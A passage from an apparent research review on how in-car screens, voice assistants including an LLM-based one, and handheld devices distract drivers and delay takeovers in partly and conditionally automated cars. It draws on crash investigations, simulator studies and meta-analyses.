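| Eating or drinking | 4.7 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| All visual-manual tasks | 13.4 | 11.8 | 22.6 |

These percentages combine manual and assisted driving, so they can't show whether Pilot Assist increased any particular activity. Drivers spent only 1.3% to 1.6% of their time operating the built-in screen, less than they spent eating and drinking, so locking it in these cars would not have prevented most of the distraction. Holding a phone accounts for most of the gap between the last nine drivers and the rest.

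The figures probably understate the screen's share of drivers' attention, because the analysts counted only manual interaction with the centre stack. A driver who studied the map for several seconds without touching it would not appear in that row. The volunteers were also driving 2017 cars. Someone who can stream video on the central display has more reason to look at it than they had, and doesn't need to touch it once the video has started.

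### Drivers choose their moments

Screen use is less dangerous when drivers limit it to moments when little can go wrong. In the doctoral dissertation *Non-driving related tasks in highly automated driving*, Wandtner (2018) tested whether drivers do this. In the first of four simulator experiments, participants drove some stretches manually and others with Level 3 automation, with a non-driving task available throughout. They did the task mostly during the automated stretches, and they started fewer new tasks when they could predict a takeover.

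Automation increased non-driving activity but shifted it to times when the car was monitoring the road, which Level 3 permits. This gives some support for allowing screens at that level. However, the finding depends on the takeover being predictable, as it is at the end of a motorway, because drivers can't plan for a crash over the next hill.

At Level 2, the most relevant evidence comes from Cooper and colleagues (2023), who studied 30 drivers over six to eight weeks. When the researchers told them which mode to use, the drivers did about as many manual non-driving tasks with Level 2 as without it. When they could choose whether to switch the automation on, they did fewer such tasks than under either instruction. This counts against the theory that automation by itself makes drivers seek distraction. Drivers who follow instructions may get bored, or those who can choose may use the automation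 where it suits them and pay attention to it. One study of 30 people isn't enough to tell which explanation is right, but it suggests that experiments with assigned modes, which are the majority, may overstate how often drivers do other tasks in ordinary use.

Self-regulation can also lead drivers to take on more demands. Vasta and Biondi think drivers try to keep the demands on them at a comfortable level, so they turn down the radio at a difficult junction and pick up the phone at a red light. By this account, a driver who looks around the cabin while the car steers itself is also regulating, by adding stimulation to a dull job. How safe this is depends on how well the driver judges the road. An empty, straight motorway at night is usually a good place to look at the screen, but not if there is a stationary car in the lane.

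### What crash investigators found

The San Antonio crash of February 2024 happened on such a road, and it is the clearest case involving a built-in screen. Traffic was sparse and the street lighting was good. The NTSB calculated that the stopped Honda was in the driver's line of sight for about 12 seconds. The Ford's cabin camera recorded where the driver looked in the last five:

- infotainment screen, 1.4 seconds
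- road, 0.4 seconds
- infotainment screen, 1.6 seconds
- road, 0.4 seconds
- infotainment screen, 1.0 second
- road, 0.2 seconds, ending in the impact

The driver therefore looked at the screen for four of the five seconds. Each look was shorter than the two-second maximum that NHTSA's guidelines for in-car devices recommend, though at 74.7 mph the car covered about 53 metres during the longest one. The danger came from the total time spent looking away. The car had issued distraction alerts 29 and 8 seconds before the crash, each after the driver had looked away for at least five seconds. Adding these periods to the final four seconds, the NTSB estimated that the driver's eyes were off the road for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds.

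The driver told police he was following directions to a charging station, and he later told Ford he might have glanced at the centre screen, where the directions were. He said he had not used his phone. Records for one phone showed no calls or texts in the previous three hours, but investigators could not obtain records for a second phone. The NTSB concluded that the distraction came "likely from the in-vehicle navigation system". It also listed the car's inability to detect the Honda and the Honda's position in a live lane as contributing factors.

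Navigation is essentially part of driving, so this crash is harder to use in arguments about entertainment. A rule against video or messaging would not have changed what was on the display. Blocking address entry while the car moves might not have helped either, because the driver was apparently reading directions rather than typing them. The crash is better evidence that a supervising driver can focus on a screen for too long even when it shows something useful.

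In the Philadelphia crash eight days later, the device was probably a phone. A cabin image from two seconds before the impact shows the driver holding an object that resembles one. Phone records rule out a call or text at that moment, but investigators had no access to the phone and could not check whether the driver was using an app. The NTSB also estimated the driver's blood alcohol at 0.14 to 0.19 grams per decilitre, above Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08, and the car was travelling at about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone. A sober driver at the legal speed might have avoided the crash, so nobody can say how much the phone contributed to it.

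In the 2018 crash in Mountain View, California, the driver was playing a game on a phone while a Level 2 system was on, and the NTSB treats the case as a clear example of deliberate misuse. In other fatal or serious crashes it has investigated, including those in Williston and Delray Beach, Florida, and Culver City, California, the NTSB inferred from the driver's failure to react to an obvious hazard that the driver was disengaged. That inference is reasonable, but it doesn't establish that the driver was using a screen or a phone.

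Ford stressed that the investigation of the two 2024 crashes had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to a CNN report carried by KTVZ. This does not contradict the NTSB, which mainly criticized how Ford had designed the system to work.

Drivers can also disengage without using a screen. On 10 September 2026, Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois wrote to the US transportation secretary, Sean Duffy, about Tesla drivers who appear to be asleep at the wheel. According to Claims Journal's *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026), he cited 43 videos that NBC News had identified, 17 of them from 2026, and called on NHTSA to ensure that carmakers guard against foreseeable misuse. Tesla has said that its systems require "fully attentive" drivers.

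The 43 videos show drivers asleep, so they don't help to measure screen use. They also can't show how often drivers fall asleep, because people film and share what is striking, and nobody knows how many hours of uneventful supervision went unfilmed.

### Why crash data rarely show screen use

The San Antonio driver's glances are known only because Ford had chosen to fit a camera that recorded gaze, the camera's module survived, and Ford worked with its supplier to decode the data. No US rule required such a camera. The recording covered only the five seconds before the crash. A separate module that should have stored information about the automation recorded nothing, and the NTSB could not read the infotainment system's data with any commercially available equipment. The camera showed that the driver was looking at the display, but the evidence about what was on it comes from the driver.

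Investigators have much less data for most crashes. Almost every new American car has an event data recorder, which stores details such as speed in the seconds before a crash. Federal rules don't require these recorders to store anything about Level 2 systems or automatic braking. In 2024 NHTSA extended the required recording from 5 seconds to 20 but added nothing about automation, and a planned proposal to do so disappeared from its agenda in 2025. The European Union already requires recorders to capture the state of a car's safety systems for the 30 seconds before a crash. In practice, this covers most of what a Level 2 system does, but not the use of a media player.

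National statistics are also incomplete because carmakers don't hear about all their crashes. Since 2021 NHTSA has required them to report certain serious crashes in which a Level 2 system was on within the previous 30 seconds. By December 2025 Tesla had reported 2,439 such crashes, about 85% of the total, while nine other carmakers had each reported fewer than ten. Tesla mostly hears of crashes from the cars themselves, but Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB. The totals therefore aren't a ranking of safety, and such a database can't be expected to show what drivers were looking at.

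The NTSB wants NHTSA to require new Level 2 cars to record whether the automation was available and engaged, which alerts the driver received and whether any system had a fault. These records would make crashes much easier to investigate. But the NTSB's minimum list does not include what the central screen was showing or whether the driver had touched it, so even if NHTSA adopted the whole list, investigators would often still have to ask the driver about screen use.

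To find out whether automation increases screen use, researchers would need logs of whole journeys showing which level of automation was on, what was on the display, when the driver touched it, where the driver was looking and whether a phone was in use. They could then compare the same person on the same stretch of road with the automation on and off. The logs would have to run for months because there are signs that behaviour changes with experience. It would also help to switch the automation off on randomly chosen days, so that drivers' preference for using it on easy roads did not distort the result.

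Whether the extra screen use causes crashes is a different matter, and it requires the same information for crashes and for ordinary driving. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the screen was in use in 20% of crashes at Level 2 but for only 5% of the time people spent driving at that level. The crash rate with the screen in use, relative to the rate without it, would be:

(20 ÷ 5) ÷ (80 ÷ 95) = 4.75

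If drivers were using the screen in 20% of crashes and for 20% of their ordinary driving, the ratio would be 1, which shows no sign of added risk. Researchers would also have to allow for traffic, speed, alcohol and the driver's habits. Some of Ford's cars already send the company part of the necessary data. They transmit a record each time the monitoring system's assessment of the driver changes, including whether the driver's eyes were on the road, but not which part of the cabin the driver was looking at instead.

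## Which interfaces load the driver most: touch, voice and multiple displays

In the last seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver was mostly looking at a screen. Spoken directions would have left his eyes free, and many cars now let drivers use speech instead of touch. Moving functions from touch to voice removes most of the danger if interfaces distract drivers by occupying their eyes and hands. But if the distraction is mental, a driver deep in conversation with the car may look straight at a hazard and still react late.

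### What multiple-resource theory predicts

The psychologist Christopher Wickens developed multiple-resource theory to predict how badly two tasks interfere when one person does both at once. Wandtner used it as the framework for the Level 3 experiments.

The first step is to describe each task by the mental resources it uses. A person takes in information by sight or hearing, processes it as words or spatial layout, and responds by speaking or using the hands. The theory also separates the resources for perceiving and thinking from those for responding. Later versions add touch and distinguish focal vision, used for reading and recognising things, from ambient vision, used for taking in the surroundings.

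Tasks interfere more when they need more of the same resources, so two visual tasks interfere more than a visual and an auditory one. Interference also depends on how demanding the tasks are. Hwang, Choi and Kim explain in *Effects of in-vehicle auditory interactions on takeover performance* that all the channels draw on a limited central capacity. Two tasks with no channel in common can therefore still interfere if together they require more thought than the person can give. Which task suffers depends on how the person divides their attention.

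Driving is mainly visual, spatial and manual, and supervising a Level 2 car is visual and spatial until the driver has to intervene. The theory then gives these predictions:

| | Touchscreen menu | Voice assistant | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it occupies | Eyes, one hand, some thought | Hearing, speech, some thought | Eyes, hearing, some thought |
| Manual driving | Strong conflict over eyes and hands | Conflict over thought only | Strong conflict over eyes |
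| Supervising at Level 2 | Conflict over eyes; the hand matters once the driver must steer | Conflict over thought only | Conflict over eyes for as long as the film lasts |
| Takeover request at Level 3 | The driver must look up and bring the hand back | The driver's eyes may already be on the road | The driver must look up, but both hands are free |

The theory counts overlaps, so it rates a touchscreen menu as worse than a video. It ignores duration, even though using a menu takes seconds and watching a film takes two hours. It also doesn't model how interference develops over time, which matters at Level 3, where the driver stops one task and starts another. Wandtner therefore treats the takeover as a short period in which the old task and driving overlap.

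### Two seconds and twelve seconds

NHTSA's 2013 guidelines for built-in displays recommend that a driver be able to complete a task with no single glance away from the road longer than 2 seconds and no more than 12 seconds of glances in total. A task meets the 12-second limit if at least 85% of participants stay within it (Monk, Ayala and colleagues, 2026, *Visual and Cognitive Demands of a Large Language Model-Powered In-vehicle Conversational Agent*). An older guideline from the carmakers' association has the same limit for single glances but allows 20 seconds in total.

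To convert these limits into distance, multiply by speed. A car at 70 mph covers 31.3 metres a second:

- one glance: 2 × 31.3 = 63 metres
- whole task: 12 × 31.3 = 376 metres

The driver looks at the road between glances, and so does not cover the 376 metres blind in one stretch. The 12-second rule ignores how long those looks at the road last, which matters a great deal. It also counts against any long task, even if each glance at the screen is brief. According to Monk and colleagues, research has not directly linked total glance time to crash risk.

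NHTSA planned separate guidelines for voice systems but has never published them. Researchers therefore apply the visual limits to these systems too, although the main load they place on drivers may be mental.

### Touch and voice in manual driving

The clearest comparison of touch with voice comes from a study in TRL's driving simulator for the British road-safety charity IAM RoadSmart. In *Interacting with Android Auto and Apple CarPlay when driving*, Ramnath, Kinnear and colleagues (2020) tested 20 drivers with each system. Everyone drove the same 15-minute route three times, once without any task, once using voice and once using touch. The tasks were to play a song on Spotify, find a radio station, set destinations, receive texts and make a call. Four times in each drive, a red bar appeared above the road and the driver had to pull a stalk as quickly as possible.

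Choosing a song by touch lengthened reaction times by 57% with CarPlay and 53% with Android Auto. Ramnath and colleagues calculate that these delays would add 19 to 25 metres to the stopping distance at motorway speed, which corresponds to 0.6 to 0.8 seconds at 70 mph. In earlier studies on the same simulated route, reaction times increased by 46% for a handheld call, 35% for texting and 27% for a hands-free call. Few people would expect texting to have a smaller effect than a handheld call, but these comparisons are rough because the samples and the way drivers responded differed between studies.

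With touch, total glance time exceeded 12 seconds for all but one of the Android Auto tasks and for most of the CarPlay tasks. With voice, both systems met NHTSA's glance limits, but drivers still reacted significantly more slowly than in the drive without tasks when they chose music on Android Auto or set a destination on CarPlay. One clear advantage of voice over touch was that drivers using it did not miss significantly more red bars than in the drive without tasks. Most participants said they normally used touch in their own cars, and after the touch drives they underestimated how long they had looked away.

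CarPlay and Android Auto did better in road tests. Ramnath and colleagues cite a 2018 study by David Strayer and colleagues, the University of Utah group that ran the AAA Foundation's tests of 30 cars. On roads with a 25 mph limit, both phone systems caused less workload than the carmakers' own systems, and even less when drivers used voice. The two results are compatible, because CarPlay may well be easier to use than a poor built-in menu and still slow a driver considerably.

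Touchscreens are especially demanding on the eyes because drivers cannot find the controls by feel, as the University of Washington press release *Drivers struggle to multitask when using dashboard touch screens, study finds* (2025) notes. In the underlying study, *Touchscreens in Motion* (2025), Shen, Hwang and colleagues had 16 young drivers steer through a simulated town while tapping circles on a 12.4-inch tablet beside the wheel. The paper's headline figure is a 41.9% increase in lane deviation, but this matches the rise in the standard deviation, from 0.086 to 0.122 metres, which measures how much the drivers differed from one another. The effect on the average distance from the centre line was real but much smaller, an increase of about 14%, from 0.355 to 0.406 metres.

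The more useful result concerns why touching a screen takes so long. Fitts's law describes how long people need to point at a target:

time = a + b × log₂(distance ÷ width + 1)

Here *a* and *b* are constants fitted to each person's movements. Under the law, small or distant buttons take longer to hit. A tap took 0.56 seconds on average in a separate group of eight people who were not driving. Among the drivers it took 1.14 seconds, and the target's size and distance hardly affected the time. In 63% of taps, drivers began reaching before they looked at the screen, and their hand sometimes hovered until they did. Shen and colleagues conclude that the delay comes mostly from finding the target, so making buttons bigger would help less than making them easier to spot. Menu structure matters for the same reason. Louveton, McCall and Engel (2024), in *Designing Touchscreen Menu Interfaces for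 In-Vehicle Infotainment Systems*, note that scrolling lists distract drivers more than structured menus do. They compared eight menu layouts and argue that designers must also consider whether the driver is reading, searching or memorising.

Shen and colleagues then added a memory task. In its hardest version, drivers listened to a series of numbers and kept repeating the one from two places back. Their average glance away from the road shortened from 1.21 to 0.89 seconds, and the share of glances longer than 2 seconds fell from 16% to 7%. These drivers had improved by NHTSA's criteria, but they were under more strain, took 20% longer over each tap and kept their lane no better than before. A standard based on glances can therefore rate drivers highest when they are under the most mental load. Averages can also hide long glances, since 16% of glances lasted more than 2 seconds when the mean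 was a seemingly safe 1.21 seconds.

### Talking to an AI assistant

Older voice systems accepted one command at a time. Assistants built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can hold a conversation, which might occupy a driver for much longer. Monk and colleagues tested a pre-release version of one such assistant, Google's Gemini Live, on public roads in Maryland. Three of the five researchers worked for the consultancy Exponent and two for Google. They recruited 32 drivers to reach a target of 24 drivers, and all 32 regularly used voice assistants.

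The researchers measured mental load with a small device attached to each driver's collarbone. It vibrated every 3 to 5 seconds, and the driver pressed a switch on one finger in response. The more a task occupies the mind, the more vibrations people miss. For comparison, the drivers also followed a map without spoken directions, made hands-free calls, and did a deliberately hard task that mixed arithmetic with memorising words.

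| Task | Vibrations missed | Average glance at the screen | Total glance time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the map | 28.7% | 0.58 s | 16.5 s |
| Hands-free call | 43.1% | 0.60 s | 13.2 s |
| Single question to Gemini Live | 44.5% | 0.70 s | 5.6 s |
| Conversation with Gemini Live | 43.0% | 0.63 s | 10.1 s |
| Arithmetic and memory | 52.3% | 0.48 s | 13.3 s |

Talking to the assistant was about as demanding as talking on the phone. The load didn't build up over the first 14 exchanges or six minutes of conversation. The hardest mental task produced the shortest glances, as it did in the simulator study by Shen and colleagues.

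The totals in the last column are misleading unless one considers how long each task took. A single question took about 35 seconds, and drivers looked at the screen for 16% of that time. Following the map took five minutes, and drivers looked at the screen for less than 6% of it. Starting Gemini Live required two taps, which probably explains much of the difference. Between glances during a single question, drivers looked at the road for only 3.9 seconds on average. Monk and colleagues cite research suggesting that about 6 seconds are enough to rebuild situation awareness, and the average for every other task was longer than that.

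Monk and colleagues conclude that their results support Gemini Live's "safe deployment in the driving environment". Their argument depends on a comparison with phone calls. Conversation slows drivers' reactions in laboratories, but naturalistic studies have not found more crashes or near-crashes among people on hands-free calls, so an assistant that is no more demanding than a call should be no more dangerous. This inference is reasonable for manual driving, with two reservations. Monk and colleagues acknowledge that the vibration test is poor at separating tasks of moderate difficulty, so it could have missed a modest difference between the assistant and a call. People may also use an assistant for things they would never discuss on the phone, such as planning a trip or having a long report read out and explained.

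Drivers are usually thought to compensate for a conversation by slowing down, leaving a bigger gap or falling silent at a difficult junction, which would explain the reassuring crash data. In a partly automated (Level 2) car, the system controls the speed and the gap. The driver can still stop talking, but has to change the settings or take over to slow down or leave a bigger gap.

### When the driver supervises

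Results from manual driving do not necessarily apply to someone supervising a Level 2 car. Lane drift, for example, is a good measure of distraction only when the driver is steering. Interfaces still compete for the driver's visual and mental attention in a Level 2 car, but the distraction may be harder to detect because the car keeps driving smoothly.

Hwang and colleagues directly tested how other tasks compete with driving for mental capacity, using only auditory tasks so that drivers could keep watching the road. Fifty drivers aged 20 to 67 supervised a simulated Level 2 car travelling at 50 km/h, 27 metres behind another vehicle. After one or two minutes, either the car in front braked suddenly or a pedestrian stepped into the road. The automation did not react or issue a takeover request, and the driver had about two seconds to prevent a collision.

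| Task | Average reaction time | Drivers who avoided a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 s | 43 of 50 |
| Listening to an audiobook | 0.91 s | 38 of 50 |
| Answering messages by voice | 1.02 s | 34 of 50 |
| Repeating the previous number | 0.96 s | 34 of 50 |
| Repeating the number from two places back | 0.98 s | 36 of 50 |

Answering messages by voice delayed the reaction by 0.14 seconds, during which the car travels just under 2 metres. Small delays matter with only two seconds available, and nine more drivers crashed than without a task. The audiobook's effect was not statistically significant, which fits the AAA Foundation's choice of an audiobook as an acceptable level of demand. But five more drivers crashed with the audiobook than without a task, so the study doesn't show that it was harmless.

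The hardest number task did not cause the most collisions. Thirteen of the 17 drivers interviewed afterwards said they had given it less attention so that they could watch the road, and their answers did become less accurate when they were supervising. Hwang and colleagues suggest that an easier task is riskier because drivers believe they can manage both. The interviews and accuracy scores support this better than the collision counts, which differ by only two drivers between the two number tasks. If they are right, dictating a message could be particularly risky, because it takes attention without seeming hard enough to put aside.

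The drivers were probably more ready than ordinary drivers would be, because they had practised the emergencies and knew that one was coming. The experiment still shows that a conversation can slow a supervising driver's reactions even when the driver is looking at the road. How often drivers looked away in the ten seconds before the emergency did not predict whether they would crash.

### What the driver is holding

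Wandtner's second experiment, at Level 3, isolates the effect of the interface well because the task stayed the same. Thirty drivers reproduced short sentences in four ways: repeating them after hearing them, reading them aloud from a fixed tablet, typing them on the fixed tablet, or typing them on a handheld tablet. Each driver also faced one takeover without a task.

The car was travelling at 120 km/h when broken-down vehicles appeared over the top of a hill. Overtaking traffic filled the next lane, so the driver had to brake. The time budget was 6 seconds, but the driver had to begin emergency braking within 4 seconds to stop in time.

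Drivers took significantly longer to put a hand on the wheel when typing on the handheld tablet than in any other condition. When the tablet was fixed in place, they were not significantly slower to do so when typing than when reading aloud. At Level 3, then, holding an object delays the hands more than typing does. Thirteen of the 30 drivers kept the tablet in one hand and steered with the other, 12 dropped it on their thighs and five put it on the passenger seat. Wandtner also cites a 2015 study by Diederichs and colleagues, which similarly found that people reading on a phone were the slowest to take over, while those reading from a display mounted high up did not differ significantly from people supervising the car.

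The differences in braking were smaller. Visual tasks tended to delay braking, but no two conditions differed significantly once Wandtner corrected for the number of comparisons. Of the 20 collisions, seven happened with the handheld tablet, four when drivers typed on the fixed tablet, four with no task and one with the purely auditory task, but this pattern could be due to chance. The theory predicted the order of the conditions fairly well, but the experiment was too small to show how much a fixed screen adds to the risk.

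The auditory result differs from that of Hwang and colleagues. They argue that the level of automation explains the difference, because only a Level 2 driver has to listen and supervise at the same time. The tasks and emergencies also differed between the studies, so confirming this explanation would require testing both levels in one experiment. A later experiment by Wandtner, with 14 drivers, gave some indication that mental effort matters at Level 3 too.

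*The Hazard Potential of Non-Driving-Related Tasks in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Markgraf, Schmidt and colleagues, 2022) tested whether it is enough to keep the driver's eyes near the road by placing a visual task in front of the windscreen. The study used a HoloLens, a mixed-reality headset that overlays images on the wearer's view. Fourteen friends and relatives of the researchers marked letters in the headset, marked letters on an ordinary display, or sorted words they heard. In a Level 3 simulator, they then had 3 seconds to react to dangers such as a red light.

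| Task | Average takeover time | Critical drives that would have ended in a crash |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 s | 38% |
| Sorting spoken words | 1.48 s | 35% |
| Ordinary display | 1.55 s | 36% |
| Mixed-reality headset | 1.31 s | 55% |

Participants wearing the headset reacted sooner than in the other two tasks, but they braked less often and were worst at avoiding a crash. One possible explanation, from multiple-resource theory, is that reading letters displayed in front of the road requires the same focal vision as watching the road, even though the driver's eyes point in the right direction.

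This evidence is suggestive at most. Each condition had about 22 critical drives, so the headset condition had only roughly four extra crashes. The statistical tests overstate the certainty because they paired each drive with every other drive by the same person, treating 14 people as more than 100 independent comparisons. Participants also answered the auditory task on a keypad, so it was not purely auditory, which may help explain why they took so long to react.

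### Alerts, mode indicators and entertainment together

In a real car, these interfaces operate at the same time, and more display area doesn't necessarily help. Shen and colleagues cite research by Ma and others in which 10- and 17-inch screens showed more information than 7- and 9-inch ones but also caused more visual distraction.

Multiple-resource theory suggests why a driver watching a film might miss an alert. A warning symbol competes with the film's picture, and a chime competes with its soundtrack. A vibration in the seat uses a sense that neither the film nor the road occupies. A takeover request should therefore use more than one sense, because the driver might not notice it otherwise. Wandtner's predictions assume a request of this kind.

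Drivers who notice an alert don't always act on it at once. In Wandtner's first experiment, most drivers who were typing a sentence when the takeover request came kept typing. They had about ten characters left and would lose money if they gave up. The car would not leave its lane for another eight seconds, so many may have judged that they had time. In the more urgent second experiment, 11 of the 15 drivers who were free to continue abandoned the handheld tablet for good as soon as the request came, but ten of the 15 kept repeating sentences aloud during the takeover. A driver might likewise keep talking to an assistant, because speech leaves the hands free to steer.

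Alerts can also mislead drivers about urgency. Markgraf and colleagues included takeover requests in situations that needed no reaction, and drivers with no other task still braked in 41% of them. Unnecessary braking on a busy motorway is itself dangerous. A more informative alert would prevent some of these mistakes, but drivers would have more to take in just as they are asked to take over.

A mode indicator can be as discreet as the one in Wandtner's simulator, a small icon behind the wheel that was white when automation was available, green when it was active and red when the driver had to take over. Mode confusion occurs when the driver is wrong about which mode the car is in. Suppose a driver takes over from Level 3 as the car leaves a traffic jam, then switches on Level 2. The car again steers and keeps its distance, so it feels the same as before. If the driver goes back to watching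 a film without checking the icon, neither the driver nor the car is monitoring the whole road. The opposite mistake, supervising a Level 3 car unnecessarily, only takes away some of the driver's leisure.

Watching a film makes the dangerous mode error more likely in principle, because it draws the driver's eyes away from the symbol that would correct the mistake. None of these experiments counted mode errors, so they can't show how often they happen. Wandtner and Markgraf and colleagues each tested a single level of automation, and their participants had just learned how it worked. An owner who moves between two levels several times on one journey has many more chances to confuse them.

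An extra display can also reduce the load if it tells the driver something useful early enough. In Wandtner's first experiment, a small additional screen above the tablet showed half of the 20 drivers where the automated stretches began and ended. This preview led them to turn down more of the typing tasks offered just before a takeover. They still accepted a fair number, perhaps because they were paid for each sentence they completed.

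## How much screen use delays a takeover

Most experiments on particular interfaces are too small to measure how much a screen delays a takeover. When Wandtner compared fixed and handheld tablets, for instance, the differences in braking could have been due to chance. Combining many experiments gives a steadier estimate. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 studies of Level 2 and higher automation, with 4,556 participants. All but five used simulators. Every study timed drivers until they braked, steered or pressed a button.

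The studies supplied 520 mean takeover times, each for one group of drivers in one experimental condition. The means averaged 2.72 seconds but ran from 0.69 to 19.79. Drivers who had to brake for a bright red stop sign took 0.87 seconds, while drivers who saw a 60-second countdown took nearly 20. To separate the effect of screens from everything else that varied, Zhang and colleagues analysed the data in three ways:

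- Within studies, they took pairs of conditions that differed in one respect and averaged the difference in seconds. This is the best evidence of cause, but each comparison rests on only 4 to 17 studies.
- Between studies, they correlated 18 features of the experiments with the mean times. This uses far more data, but it can mistake one feature for another that tends to accompany it.
- A mixed-effects model combined both kinds of information. It estimated what each feature contributed with the others held constant, and allowed every study its own starting level.

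The table gives the main within-study results. An asterisk marks those from five or fewer studies.

| Comparison | Average change in takeover time |
|---|---|
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Visual task with the hands free, against no task | +0.29 s |
| Large time budget, against a small one | +1.35 s |
| Eyes closed, against alert with no task* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic, against none* | +0.49 s |
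| Takeover request, against none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, against the first | −1.00 s |
| Request with sound, against a visual one* | −1.41 s |

### Fixed screens and handheld devices

A car at 130 km/h covers 36.1 metres a second, so the two delays from non-driving tasks correspond to these distances:

- handheld device: 1.33 × 36.1 = 48 metres
- visual task with the hands free: 0.29 × 36.1 = 10 metres

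A Level 3 car still drives itself over those metres, but the driver has that much less distance left for the manoeuvre. If the request gives the driver 10 seconds' warning, the delay from using a handheld device takes up 13% of that time, and the delay from using a fixed screen takes up 3%.

The mixed-effects model gives the same ranking with smaller differences. For an urgent Level 3 takeover with an audible request and no other road users to consider, it predicts 1.95 seconds without a visual task, 2.15 seconds with one on a fixed device and 2.71 seconds with one on a handheld device. A visual task lengthens the takeover by about 10%, and holding the device adds another 26%. Because these effects are proportional, holding the device adds more time to a slower takeover. It adds 0.56 seconds in the urgent case and 0.89 seconds when the takeover is not urgent, raising the time from 3.43 to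 4.32 seconds. The handheld delay of 1.33 seconds is therefore better read as an average over a particular set of experiments than as a constant.

The 1.33 and 0.29 seconds also come from different sets of comparisons, so subtracting one from the other does not isolate the effect of holding a device. That would require people to do the same task with the device held and mounted. *The impact of Non-Driving Related Tasks on Take-over Performance*, by Jarosch, Gold and colleagues, describes several experiments that come close. In one by Zeeb and colleagues, drivers read an article on a tablet. When they had to steer, they took over in 2.25 seconds with the tablet mounted and 2.8 seconds while holding it. When they had to brake, the times were 2.9 and 3.1 seconds. The smaller difference for braking makes sense, since holding a tablet leaves the feet free.

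Marberger and colleagues found a larger gap on real roads, in non-critical situations. Drivers needed 3.5 seconds to take over after playing Tetris on a mounted touchscreen and 5.0 seconds after reading a printed magazine. The tasks differed here, but a magazine is hardly more absorbing than Tetris, so most of the gap probably came from putting the magazine down. In the same project, drivers who had been rummaging in a bag on the back seat took 5.1 seconds, which suggests that posture matters as well as what drivers are holding.

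Jarosch and colleagues found small and inconsistent effects for fixed screens. Writing e-mails on a built-in touchscreen made no difference to takeover time in one experiment, and reading on the instrument display added a non-significant 0.1 seconds in another. All seven team members worked for carmakers or a supplier, which have an interest in concluding that built-in screens are preferable. But Zhang and colleagues, who worked at universities and research institutes, reached the same conclusion. They recommend that drivers not use handheld devices if an urgent takeover is possible, and consider a mounted display potentially safer.

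These averages support the case for permitting the fixed screen at Level 3, at least on the narrow claim that it delays a takeover less than a phone does. They give little support for permitting it at Level 2. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests in which two cars asked the driver to take over only about half a second before they left their lane. Even the fastest group among the 520 averaged 0.69 seconds. With so late a warning, only a driver who was already watching the road could have kept the car in its lane, so a screen would be harmful because it distracted the driver before the request.

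### Why drivers take longer when they have longer

A large time budget lengthened takeovers about as much as a handheld device did. Zhang and colleagues explain this with Heikki Summala's distinction, from research on braking, between how fast drivers can respond and how fast they want to. A driver with time to spare may sensibly check the mirrors and adjust the seat before taking the wheel.

Eriksson and Stanton's earlier review (2017), which Zhang and colleagues summarise, shows the pattern for the four most common time budgets. The last column is the time budget minus the takeover time.

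| Time budget | Mean takeover time | Time left |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s |

Drivers with 7 seconds took nearly three times as long as those with 3 seconds, yet had about twice as much time left. Zhang and colleagues therefore argue that a low mean takeover time should not necessarily be a design target. A very quick response can be a sign of danger, because people respond fastest when something is about to hit them. (What they do with the remaining time is a matter of takeover quality.)

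Mean takeover times are a little too low in experiments with short time budgets, because researchers often leave out drivers who crash or never respond. These include some of the slowest drivers, such as one who needs 5 seconds but has only 3.

Urgency also helps explain why a non-driving task affects takeover in some experiments but not in others. In an emergency, all drivers hurry and the differences between tasks shrink, but when the takeover is less urgent, drivers can finish what they were doing. Jarosch and colleagues make this point about handheld devices, which had a larger effect in the less urgent experiments.

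### Finishing the text first

In *Text a Bit Longer or Drive Now?*, Ch, Fortier and colleagues (2024) studied how drivers leave a task. In two simulator experiments, each with 24 people, drivers texted on a handheld phone until the car asked them to take over within either 10 or 30 seconds. The road was straight and empty apart from one car ahead. The researchers used an eye tracker to distinguish two strategies: suspension, in which drivers put the phone aside and drove, and interleaving, in which they looked at the road, went back to the phone and only then took over.

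| | Suspension | Interleaving |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: first look at the road | 7.3 s | 1.4 s |
| First experiment: automation switched off | 8.0 s | 11.9 s |
| Second experiment: first look at the road | 10.2 s | 3.4 s |
| Second experiment: automation switched off | 11.8 s | 13.3 s |

Drivers who alternated between the phone and the road took over later but looked at the road much sooner. The others apparently kept their eyes on the phone for several seconds after the request, then looked up and took control almost immediately. Judged by takeover time alone, they would seem readier to drive, which is at least debatable. The long average takeover times partly reflect the 30-second time budget, and similar times should not be expected in an emergency.

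In the first experiment, drivers interleaved in about 3% of takeovers with the 10-second budget and 11% with the 30-second one. The type of task (reading news, recalling personal facts or writing directions) made no difference. In the second experiment, drivers played a guessing game by text and were told to prioritize either the game or driving. The fitted model implies that, with 10 seconds available, instructions to prioritize the game raised a typical driver's chance of interleaving from about 5% to 20%. With 30 seconds, the chance was around 45% under either instruction.

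Drivers who had asked three or more questions when the request came were also more likely to finish the round of the game before driving than those who had asked one or two. Similarly, Wandtner found that drivers kept typing when they had only a few characters left. So part of the delay that experimenters attribute to a screen comes from drivers choosing to finish what they are doing, and that part should vary with how much they care about the task and how urgent the request seems. It may also depend on who chose the task. Jarosch and colleagues cite an experiment in which drivers took over in 2.4 seconds from tasks they had chosen and in 3 seconds when the same kind of task was compulsory.

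### Switching from one task to another

Multiple-resource theory fits Level 2, where the driver supervises the car and does something else at the same time. Shi and Bengler (2022) argue in *Overall Effects of Non-Driving Related Activities’ Characteristics on Takeover Performance* that task-switching theory better describes Level 3, where the driver does one task and then another.

They use a model by the psychologists Rubinstein, Meyer and Evans. Applied to someone watching a film, it divides the mental side of a takeover into five steps:

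1. The driver drops the goal of following the film and adopts the goal of driving.
2. The driver takes in the traffic.
3. The driver sets aside the habits that suited the film and calls up those for driving.
4. The driver chooses a response, such as braking.
5. The driver carries it out.

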